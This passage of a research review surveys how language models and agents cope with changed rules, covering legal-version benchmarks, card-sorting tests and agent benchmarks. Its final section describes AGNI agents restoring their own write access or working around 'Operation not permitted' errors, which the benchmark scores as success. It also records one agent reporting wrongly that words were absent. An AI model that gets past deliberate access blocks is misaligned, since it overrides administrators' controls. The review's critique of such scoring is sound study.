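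| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.3% | 13.5% | 47.4% |
| LegalOne-8B | 80.0% | 9.3% | 28.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 74.6% | 9.2% | 39.4% |
| GLM-4.7 | 78.7% | 8.0% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3-80B | 79.8% | 2.8% | 38.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 76.5% | 2.0% | 35.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.0% | 1.4% | 11.3% |

All nine models scored above 70% when the Code applied and below 25% when an older law did. Depending on the model, 69% to 94% of errors came from citing the Code when an older law applied, and at most 14% came from citing an older law when the Code applied.

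Newer models do better on old-law cases but still favour the Code. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 41% on old-law cases and 68% on new-law cases at its medium reasoning setting. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 32% and 72% at its highest reasoning setting. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 12% on old-law cases and 79% on new-law cases, so medium reasoning raised its old-law score by about 29 points and lowered its new-law score by about 11. A model that cited old laws more often without regard to the facts would lose roughly as much as it gained. Reasoning therefore seems to help GPT-5.6 Sol tell the cases apart, although it also causes some new mistakes. At the maximum reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol's old-law score fell to 33%.

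### Statutes and dated values in Germany and Norway

With the Chinese judgments, the model has to decide which event matters. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) sets an easier problem, with questions written around a specific date. A language model drafted 697 questions about German statutes, and legal experts kept 312. Some depend on an amendment made after a model's knowledge cutoff. In one, a tenant objects by email to a landlord's notice in February 2025. The objection is valid, but until the end of 2024 it would have needed a handwritten signature.

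Without access to any sources, ChatGPT-5.1 gave the right outcome on 40% of these questions, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 24%. Prior and colleagues point out that many questions have a yes-or-no answer, so guessing would get about half of those right. When they also scored the reasoning, neither model gave a fully correct answer. Claude declined to answer 22 of the 115 questions, and ChatGPT never declined. The models were told to rely only on the legal texts provided, but this version of the test included none, so declining was reasonable, unlike ChatGPT's confident answers.

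Other questions call for an earlier version of the law. In one, a police officer orders a blood test for a suspected drunk driver in March 2017 without asking the judge on duty. The order was unlawful then, but it would have been lawful from late August that year. On questions like this about a single provision, ChatGPT-5.2 applied exactly the right version 35% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 15% and DeepSeek-V3.2 12%. These three models were not tested on questions about recent amendments, so it is unclear from these scores whether they favour new law or are unreliable on German statutes in general.

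In *norregel*, Nicolaysen (2026) asked for numbers in Norwegian law, such as tax rates, fees and age limits, that applied on a stated date. Each of the 880 questions in the main analysis comes with the provision's recorded history, so wrong answers can be compared with earlier and later values to separate outdated answers from other mistakes. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 46.7% correctly without looking anything up. Only 6.5% of its answers were outdated, while 46.4% were wrong in other ways, mostly with numbers that appear nowhere in the recorded history.

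Nicolaysen also *preregistered* a second test, publishing the hypotheses and analysis plan before running it. One hypothesis was that a model gives more outdated answers about values that took effect after its cutoff. Across five models, outdated answers were 17.8 percentage points more common for these values, with a 95% interval of 7.7 to 28.9. However, the provisions with recent changes also had more old values, so a guess was more likely to match one by accident. When Nicolaysen counted only the most recent different value as outdated, the gap shrank to 3.9 points, with an interval of −3.6 to 12.7. He therefore does not consider the support for the hypothesis robust. Only 115 usable answers concerned values from after a cutoff.

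### Do the errors point towards the old rule or the new one?

Models seem to favour old rules in code studies and new ones in court cases. Part of this difference comes from how the tests are designed. A study that counts deprecated functions can only detect errors in which the model applies an outdated rule. Prior and colleagues' historical questions have the opposite limitation, because the current law is always a wrong answer.

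TALD-Bench has equal numbers of old-law and new-law cases, so the mix of cases can't explain why its models overwhelmingly erred towards the Code. The Norwegian questions also allow errors in both directions, but there the split was nearly even. In the first run, 57 of Claude Opus 5.5's wrong answers matched an earlier value, 49 matched a later value, and 359 matched nothing in the history. The comparison is rough because not every question has both earlier and later values to confuse with the right one.

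Language models therefore don't consistently favour either the older or the latest version of a rule. The difference may arise because the Norwegian questions state the date that matters, while the Chinese cases contain several dates and ask only which provisions apply. None of the studies described here tested this by asking the same models about the same rules in both forms.

When a model systematically favors new law, the danger also depends on how the law changed. Suppose a haulier asks a model whether a past trip across a bridge was legal. If the city has closed the bridge since the trip, a model that applies the new rule will wrongly treat a legal crossing as a violation. If the city has reopened the bridge since the trip, the model will wrongly treat an illegal crossing as legal.

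### Why do models choose the wrong version?

Huang and colleagues tested several explanations for the errors on old-law cases. The table adds two that they did not test.

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't know the old and new laws apart | 50 questions that quote a provision and ask which of two laws it comes from | 88% to 100% correct |
| The model doesn't know the rules for choosing between them | 16 questions about when the Code applies to earlier events | All models above 80% |
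| The model reasons too poorly to apply what it knows | Comparison with scores on three general tests of reasoning | Weak correlations of 0.15 to 0.19 |
| The model doesn't check which version applies unless told to | A reminder about dates and retroactivity | Old-law scores rose for all nine models |
| The training text contains much more about the Code | Not tested | Unknown |
| Later training, which rewards good answers, strengthens the habit of applying current law | Not tested | Unknown |

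These results suggest that the models have much of the necessary knowledge but often don't use it. However, the knowledge questions are much easier than the cases. They have two options, and Huang and colleagues chose provisions with major changes, which are the easiest to tell apart. Asking which law a provision comes from also signals to the model that versions matter, as the reminder does.

A longer hint summarising the rules and their exceptions raised Qwen3-80B's old-law score further, from 39% to 51%, but Claude Opus 4.6's only from 11% to 16%. Neither hint helped every model version. A version of Qwen3-30B that answers without a long chain of reasoning scored 29% with no hint, higher than any model in the main comparison, but the longer hint lowered its score to 16%.

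With the hints, old-law scores also correlated more strongly with general reasoning ability. The correlation with a programming test rose from 0.19 to 0.76 with the longer hint, though this is based on only ten model configurations. This fits the idea that strong models can work out the right version once a hint raises the question. In four models, the hints also made the next word less predictable where the output discussed versions of the law, as one would expect if the models were no longer defaulting to one version. But greater uncertainty didn't always come with greater accuracy, and the measurement can't show that one caused the other.

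A more serious gap is that Huang and colleagues tested the hints only on old-law cases. A reminder about retroactivity might lead a model to cite old laws more often in every case, including those the Code governs. A test would have to include new-law cases to show that the hints improve the model's judgment rather than just shift its preference toward old laws.

The amount of text about each version could explain why code and law differ. Programs written before a function changed may greatly outnumber those written since, while legal discussion since 2021 may focus on the Code. Testing this would require access to the training data, or a model trained on a controlled mixture of old and new text. Another possible explanation is that models treat newer documents as more relevant. Prior and colleagues cite an experiment by Fang and co-authors in which language models ranked passages for a search.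 Passages moved up the ranking when they were given a more recent invented date, even though their content stayed the same. This supports the explanation for search results, but not necessarily for court cases where the model has no documents to rank.

### Does supplying the current rule solve the problem?

The simplest remedy is to give the model the right text. This helps a lot, as the documentation did for code, but the model must still find the provision that applies and follow it.

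Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026), in *Time Present and Time Past*, tested which version of a revised rule language models apply, using Bangladesh's customs rules. Their benchmark, TIDE, has 3,050 questions about 644 official documents issued between 1969 and 2025. An amending document typically says what it replaces and from which date, so a careful reader can work out which duty rate applied on any day.

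The study tested nine models with no documents, with passages retrieved by a search system, and with the documents that contain the answer. GPT-5.2 averaged 35% across the eight types of task with no documents, 57% with the search results and 68% with the right documents, which was the best average in the study. Search worked especially badly when a question needed the whole history of a rule. GPT-5.2 put 66% of sets of amendments in the right order with the full documents, but only 31% with the retrieved passages. The search system matched passages by meaning and ignored dates, so it could miss an amendment in the middle of the sequence.

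The models did worst on 116 questions that began by confidently stating the wrong version of the rule. No model scored above 28% on these, even with the right documents in the same prompt. Strict marking may explain part of the low score, since an answer with the right rule but the wrong effective date scored zero. Still, people often paste an outdated rule into a question, and the result suggests that adding the official text won't reliably correct the error.

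A system can avoid some of this confusion by removing the wrong versions of a rule before the model sees them. Prior and colleagues built one that reads the date in a question, discards every version of the law that was not in force on that date, and then gives the model the relevant provisions. On historical questions about a single provision, this raised the share of correct outcomes from 35% to 81% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 50% to 73% for ChatGPT-5.2. DeepSeek-V3.2 improved much less, from 37% to at most 50%.

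Ordinary web search was less reliable, raising Claude to 64% but leaving ChatGPT slightly below its score without search. On a scale from 0 to 1, models with web search also scored 0.20 to 0.24 higher on questions about events after October 2014 than on questions about earlier events. Prior and colleagues suggest that search engines tend to return current versions of statutes. They describe their overall evidence of a bias towards recent law as mixed, because the difference was significant only with web search.

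Developers can also give a written policy to a separate classifier that checks each request or proposed action. They can then change the rule by editing the policy, without retraining the classifier. If the city closes the bridge, one new sentence replaces thousands of demonstrations. But the classifier is also a model that has to read the policy correctly, so it can make the same mistakes about dates and versions.

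Another approach is *model editing*, which adjusts a small part of a trained model so that it gives a new answer in place of an old one. Lin and colleagues tested ten editing methods on three small code models, with 1.3 to 3 billion parameters, using only prompts that the original model had answered with a deprecated function. The method that was best at producing the replacement also changed the model's answers about unrelated functions. Lin and colleagues reduced this side effect by editing only the layers that mattered for the function in question and leaving alone those that mattered for all functions. This improved the preservation of unrelated answers by 46% to 79%, depending on the model.

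*Unlearning* makes the old answer less likely without specifying a new one. This suits code, because a deprecated function often has several reasonable alternatives. In *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) compared eight unlearning methods on three models of similar size. Functions deprecated after a model's knowledge cutoff, where its knowledge was most out of date, were considerably harder to remove than those deprecated before it.

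Erasing the old version is also a mistake when people still need it. A program that must run with an old library may need the deprecated function, and a court hearing a dispute from 2016 needs the law of 2016. A model that had forgotten China's old Contract Law would make more of the errors that TALD-Bench records. For such tasks, storing every version with its dates is safer than editing the model, if the system can work out which date to look up.

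### What written rules leave open

Prior and colleagues wrote each question around a single date, so their system can find the date in the question. Real disputes often involve several dates. Huang and colleagues describe a case decided in 2023 about a guarantee given in 2016, five years before the Civil Code took effect. A system that looked up the law of 2023 would retrieve the wrong version, and no filter can correct that until the model or a lawyer decides which event determines the version that applies.

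The date of an event may not be enough to determine which version of a law applies. China's Supreme People's Court generally applies the old law to events before 2021, but it lets courts apply a new provision to them if the provision better protects the parties' rights or if the old law had no rule on the point. A single contract can also fall under both laws, with the old law covering what the parties did before 2021 and the Code covering what they did afterwards. To choose the right version, a model therefore needs the transition rules as well as the text and dates of each version.

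A law can also enter into force on one date and take effect from another, which caused errors in Nicolaysen's own data. In the final check of 40 questions, a second extraction from the legal sources matched all 40 values but only 38 of the starting dates. A wider search found ten questions with the wrong starting date, all about two provisions of the tax law. The amendments had entered into force immediately but with effect from a particular income year, and his program had missed the second part. Five of the questions had the wrong answer as a result, and he excluded them.

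Gaps are harder to repair because no text supplies the answer. Suppose the city bans "trucks" from the bridge and someone arrives in a camper van built on a truck chassis. The notice doesn't settle whether the van is banned. Evidence of how the police and the courts have treated similar vehicles would help, so past examples remain useful even when the learner has the current rule in writing.

Practice can also differ from the written rule. The police may tolerate trucks under 5 tonnes on a bridge officially closed to all trucks, or the city may repeal the ban but leave the old sign standing. A model that reads only the notice will describe the official rule correctly but predict traffic badly, while one that learns only from traffic may mistake tolerated violations for permitted ones. If the task is to obey the rule, the model should follow the current text wherever it is clear, and can use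 practice to interpret words such as "truck". This works only while someone keeps the text up to date and makes sure the model receives it, which an agent can't count on if the rule changes unannounced during its task.

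## Do language-model agents notice a rule change that nobody announces?

An *agent* is a language model that works in steps, such as running commands on a computer, and receives the result of each one. If a rule changes partway through a task and nobody announces the change, the agent has to infer it from those results.

Adapting to an unannounced rule change takes four abilities, and an agent can have some without the others. Suppose the city closes the bridge to trucks, and a truck driver who always crosses it gets a fine. The first ability is encountering evidence of the change, which the driver did only by crossing. The second is recognising that the fine conflicts with what they believed, rather than dismissing it as a clerical error. The third is revising the rule correctly, by concluding that the bridge is closed to trucks and not that they were speeding. The fourth is acting on the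 revision by taking the tunnel.

### A card game with a hidden rule

Psychologists have studied this kind of adaptation since the 1940s with the *Wisconsin Card Sorting Test*. The player sees four cards that differ in the colour, shape and number of their symbols, and has to match each new card to one of the four. The hidden rule is to match by colour, shape or number. The player learns only whether each match was right. After a run of correct matches, often ten, the rule switches without warning.

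The most revealing mistake is *perseveration*, or continuing to follow the old rule after the switch. Some perseveration is unavoidable because, if each rule points to a different card, even a perfect player gets the first match after a switch wrong. They must then guess between the two remaining rules, so they average 1.5 mistakes per switch.

A single wrong answer proves that the rule has changed, whereas a learner counting crossings in the bridge example needed about 69 trips to detect a closure. Every answer also gets feedback, so the player can't miss a change by avoiding the relevant action.

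Three studies of language models on this test reached very different results. The first, *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, April 2025), gave a text version to six open models from 2024 with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The models sorted 102 cards, and the rule switched every 10 to 15 cards. They were right only 27% to 44% of the time, compared with 70% to 80% for people in older studies. A player who picked one rule and never changed it would be right about a third of the time.

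Perseverative errors, in which a model kept following the old rule, made up 31% to 50% of all answers, even though the instructions had said that the rule would change. These errors didn't become rarer as a model saw more cards under the new rule.

A month later, *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility* (Hao, Alexandre and Yu, 2025) reported almost the opposite for GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each test had 64 cards, and the rule switched after ten correct matches in a row. The score was the number of completed runs of ten divided by five. When the models read the cards as text and reasoned step by step, they scored 0.92 to 1.00, compared with 0.95 for 30 human participants. When they had to answer directly, none scored above 0.10.

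The two studies therefore agree more than their headline results suggest. De Langis and colleagues did not let their models reason step by step, because the human test requires quick answers. The models in the second study also failed under this restriction. Model size may also explain part of the difference, since the second study used larger commercial models.

However, the low scores for direct answers don't all reflect a failure to adapt. In Hao and colleagues' version, the rule switches only after ten correct answers in a row, and most direct-answer runs never got that far. The few text runs that did reach a switch show strong perseveration. The published averages imply that the models followed the old rule on 56% to 74% of the remaining cards.

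Hao and colleagues also checked whether the models had memorised a famous test. They replaced the cards with invented planetary systems that differed in orbit, atmosphere and number of moons. The results followed the same pattern, so memorisation is unlikely to explain them.

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* that, by March 2026, the strongest models could match or beat people on the text version. They tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, mostly with reasoning switched on. A harder version added background colour as a fourth possible rule.

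Models did worse when they saw pictures of the cards, while the 11 human participants did only slightly worse. With pictures, weaker models made most of their mistakes after they had found the right rule. Some drifted away from it, and others returned to a rule that feedback had already shown was wrong.

The scores from 2025 are now mainly of historical interest because the models tested are several generations old, and the weakest scores come from models that had no chance to reason. But a good score on card sorting shows only that a model can switch between a few known rules when every mistake is obvious. In many real tasks, the evidence of a rule change is weaker, and the agent has to look for it.

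### A rule that changes halfway through a job

In October 2026, Wang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *AdaExploreBench*, published a test in which agents have to gather much of the evidence themselves. Each of its 256 episodes gives the agent a job in finance, healthcare, cybersecurity or manufacturing. The agent sees cases described by eight numbers and chooses one of four actions, ordered from mildest to strongest. The best action depends on three of the eight numbers, called factors, through a hidden rule from one of four families:

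- An additive rule adds up the factors, so a high value on one can make up for a low value on another.
- A conjunctive rule requires every factor to meet its condition, so the weakest one decides.
- A disjunctive rule requires only one factor to meet its condition, so the strongest one decides.
- A lexicographic rule checks the factors in a fixed order and stops at the first decisive one.

The agent knows the four families but not which one applies, which factors matter or whether the rule will change. It works through 12 batches of eight cases. Before each batch, it can invent up to 16 test cases and see what every action would earn in each. After the batch, it sees what its own choices earned. The cases in that batch then disappear from its record, but its earnings and test cases remain.

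The rule changes after the fifth, sixth or seventh batch. A new factor replaces one of the old ones, and another of the old factors reverses direction, so that high values favour milder actions instead of stronger ones, or vice versa.

In one episode, the agent supervises production in a factory. At first, falling output calls for stronger action. After the rule change, it calls for milder action, and a forecast of machine downtime replaces the expected repair time as a factor. GPT-6 Sol identified the new factor but missed the reversal, although it had run two tests that differed only in the output trend and their results pointed to the new direction. When a line with falling output had an order to fill, it still chose the strongest action, which was to move the order to another line. The best choice was to change the sequence of work on the same line.

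The main score, *calibrated accuracy*, gives partial credit for actions nearly as good as the best one. Choosing at random scores 0% on average, and always choosing the best action scores 100%. Agents also reported, just before the switch and again at the end, which factors they thought mattered and in which direction. The change score is an F1 score comparing the differences between those two reports with the real changes.

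| Model | Accuracy | Change score | Accuracy with no switch | Accuracy with past cases shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67% | 64% | Not tested | Not tested |
| GPT-6 Sol | 62% | 48% | 62% | 67% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 53% | 45% | 68% | 70% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 38% | 26% | 51% | 34% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35% | 10% | 41% | 52% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 21% | 10% | 23% | 37% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 12% | 14% | 12% | 28% |
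| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% | 6% | 9% | 14% |

The eight models don't include GPT-6 Astra or any of Anthropic's Claude models, so the table doesn't show the limit of what current agents can do. It also has no human score, because the volunteers rated the episodes for realism but didn't play them.

Removing the switch raised accuracy by an average of 6.2 points across six models, and leaving past cases in the agent's record raised it by 9.4. With Qwen3.5 9B, the seventh model given these extra tests, the averages are 5.3 and 10.3. These averages understate the harm after a switch, since about half of the cases come before it. In the six models that did clearly better than chance, accuracy fell by an average of 27 points in the first batch after the switch. By the last two batches it was still 7 to 19 points below its earlier level, even though the agents had about as long to learn the new rule as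 the old one.

GPT-6 Sol gained only 0.6 points from removing the switch. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the model already performing close to its limit, but that is hard to reconcile with its drop in accuracy after the switch. GPT-6 Sol may instead have learned the rule less thoroughly when there was no switch, because it ran only 57 tests per episode, compared with 99 when there was one.

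Showing past cases helped every model except Qwen3.8 27B, which lost 4 points because it relied on the record and ran far fewer tests of its own. After the switch, part of that record was out of date. This is similar to the pooling error, except that the model could check whether the old cases still applied.

The most direct way for an agent to check for a rule change is to repeat an old test. The results contain no randomness, so a different result on the same test proves that the rule has changed. Most models rarely repeated old tests. GPT-6 Luna repeated fewer than one per episode on average, and in 66% of episodes it gave the same report at the end as before the rule changed.

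But repeating tests only helps if the agent interprets the results correctly. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash repeated 16 old tests per episode and Gemini 3.8 Flash only 10, yet Gemini was better at identifying what had changed. Across seven models, requiring agents to test before every batch raised the average number of tests per episode from 43 to 63 but didn't improve average accuracy. The agents may have chosen uninformative tests, though Wang and colleagues didn't measure test quality directly.

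Reversals were harder to identify than replacements. Even Gemini 3.8 Flash reported only 28% of the reversals correctly, compared with 74% of the changes that made up a replacement. The scoring explains some of this gap, because an agent gets credit for a reversal only if it reports the right direction both before and after the switch. Still, the factory example shows how an agent can update its list of relevant factors while keeping an outdated belief about one of them.

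### Breaking an assumption behind a successful session

Agents that work on computers usually have a goal that stays the same while the system around them changes. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, built a method called AGNI to test this in September 2026. Its agents work in a *terminal*, where they type commands and read the output. AGNI creates a changed version of a task as follows:

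1. Have GPT-5.5 attempt the original task eight times, and keep the task if at least one attempt succeeds.
2. Use another copy of the model to list the assumptions behind the successful attempts, such as that a folder is writable or that a program behaves normally.
3. Change the computer so that one of these assumptions is false, without changing the instructions or the test for success.
4. Check that the original reference solution now fails and an adapted one works.
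5. Have GPT-5.5 attempt the changed task eight times. Keep it only if at least one attempt succeeds, every success involves adapting to the change, and no attempt cheats.

In one task, the agent must count the log-file lines that contain words such as "ERROR". In the changed version, the files store the same text in a different encoding, so an ordinary search finds nothing. In one run, GPT-5.5 noticed that the zero counts were suspicious but repeated its searches and reported that the words didn't appear. In a run with the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the agent inspected the raw files, found the new encoding and counted correctly.

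Singh and colleagues tested seven models on 345 pairs of original and changed tasks from three collections. The changes lowered the average success rate from 84% to 53% in the first collection, from 64% to 38% in the second and from 56% to 40% in the third. The table shows results from the first collection, along with the share of runs on changed tasks in which the agent repeated an approach that had already failed.

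| Model | Success on original tasks | Success on changed tasks | Runs that repeated a failed approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 75% | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 95% | 62% | 15% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 93% | 75% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89% | 74% | 17% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 79% | 29% | 28% |
| Grok 4.20 | 72% | 36% | 41% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 65% | 24% | 28% |

Agents that did better on the original tasks did not always do better after the rules changed. GPT-5.4 mini beat DeepSeek V4 Flash before the changes but scored 12 points lower after them. These drops don't show how often agents fail in ordinary use, because Singh and colleagues kept only changes that broke a working solution. The selection may also favour GPT-5.5, because they kept a changed task only if GPT-5.5 had solved it at least once.

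The agents usually encountered the changed part of the system. In the first collection, at least 95% of each model's runs on changed tasks used the affected program or file. Singh and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to label each step of the runs. According to these labels, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 recognised that something was wrong equally often, in about 80% of runs. But GPT-5.5 identified the cause in 79% of runs and found a working alternative in 78%, while Grok 4.20 did so in 55% and 47%. In about a quarter of its runs, Grok 4.20 recognised that something was wrong but never correctly explained it.

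This comparison has two weaknesses. GPT-5.5 judged both its own runs and those of its competitors, and it ran with high reasoning effort while Grok 4.20 ran without reasoning. More reasoning often helps on these tasks. Raising GPT-5.4 mini's effort from low to high increased its success on changed tasks from 42% to 62%, but Kimi 2.6 did best at medium effort.

Correctly identifying the cause of an obstacle seems to matter even when the agent changes its approach. GPT-5.5 completed 96% of the tasks in which it identified the cause before changing its approach, but only 68% of those in which it changed its approach without identifying the cause. For Grok 4.20, the figures were 64% and 20%. Some tasks may be harder both to diagnose and to finish, so better diagnosis might not close the whole gap.

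Telling the agents exactly what had changed, but not how to respond, recovered an average of 72% of the success they had lost. The remaining 28% reflects the difficulty of the changed tasks, since agents lost it even when they knew about the change.

Training can also help. Singh and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3 8B, on 8,000 ordinary terminal tasks. Its success rose from 36% to 57% on original tasks but only from 7% to 11% on changed ones. When half of the training tasks were changed versions of the other half, success on changed tasks reached 29%, and it reached 38% when the model also had to label each command with its purpose, such as diagnosing a problem or revising its approach. The same method produced the changes in training and evaluation, so the model may have learned to expect this kind of obstacle.

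### Which ability does each test measure?

| Ability | Card sorting | AdaExploreBench | AGNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting the evidence | Guaranteed, because every answer gets feedback | The number of tests an agent runs, and its gain from seeing past cases | Whether the agent used the changed part and the output revealed the change |
| Recognising it | Not measured separately | Only indirectly, through identical reports before and after the switch | Whether the agent treated the output as unexpected |
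| Revising the rule | Not measured separately | The change score | Whether the agent identified the cause |
| Acting on the revision | Correct answers and perseverative errors | Accuracy after the switch | Whether a new approach worked and the agent finished the task |

The card-sorting scores combine the last three abilities. A model that keeps matching by colour may not have registered the word "wrong", or may have registered it and drawn a mistaken conclusion. A reader might be able to tell which from the model's reasoning, but not from its score.

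AdaExploreBench separates what an agent believes from what it does, but it measures less clearly whether the agent missed evidence of the rule change. Showing the agent past cases helps it learn the original rule as well as notice the change, so the resulting 9.4-point gain doesn't measure only missed evidence of the change. AGNI is the only one of these tests that directly measures whether an agent recognizes the change, and it relies on another model to interpret what the agent wrote.

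The bottleneck also depends on the task. Terminal agents nearly always run into the change, because AGNI puts it in the path of a strategy that used to work. In AdaExploreBench, the agent has to decide what to test, so it can miss evidence it could have gathered without giving anything up.

### Is the action broken or forbidden?

None of these tests is mainly about prohibitions. In card sorting, the switch changes which answer is correct. In AdaExploreBench, it changes how much each action earns, but every action remains allowed. An agent can also try any action on an invented case without real consequences, while a driver who tests a closed bridge risks a fine.

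AGNI comes closest to testing this, because one of its four types of change concerns what the agent is permitted or able to do. For example, a folder it needs may become read-only. But Singh and colleagues count it as successful adaptation if the agent restores its own write access and finishes the task. That makes sense if the folder became read-only by mistake, but the same commands break a rule if an administrator locked it on purpose.

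The output often doesn't show whether the cause is a fault or a new ban. In another AGNI task, a command for starting a server fails with the message "Operation not permitted", and the successful agent starts the server another way. That does no harm if the error is a fault, but if someone has banned starting the server, the agent should stop. AGNI rewards agents for getting past the error, so a high score could come from an agent that adapts well to faults and ignores new bans.

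Singh and colleagues suggest that similar environments could test whether agents respect access boundaries. Such a test would need to mix tasks where the agent should stop or ask when blocked with tasks where the block is only a fault. Otherwise an agent could pass by always continuing or always giving up.
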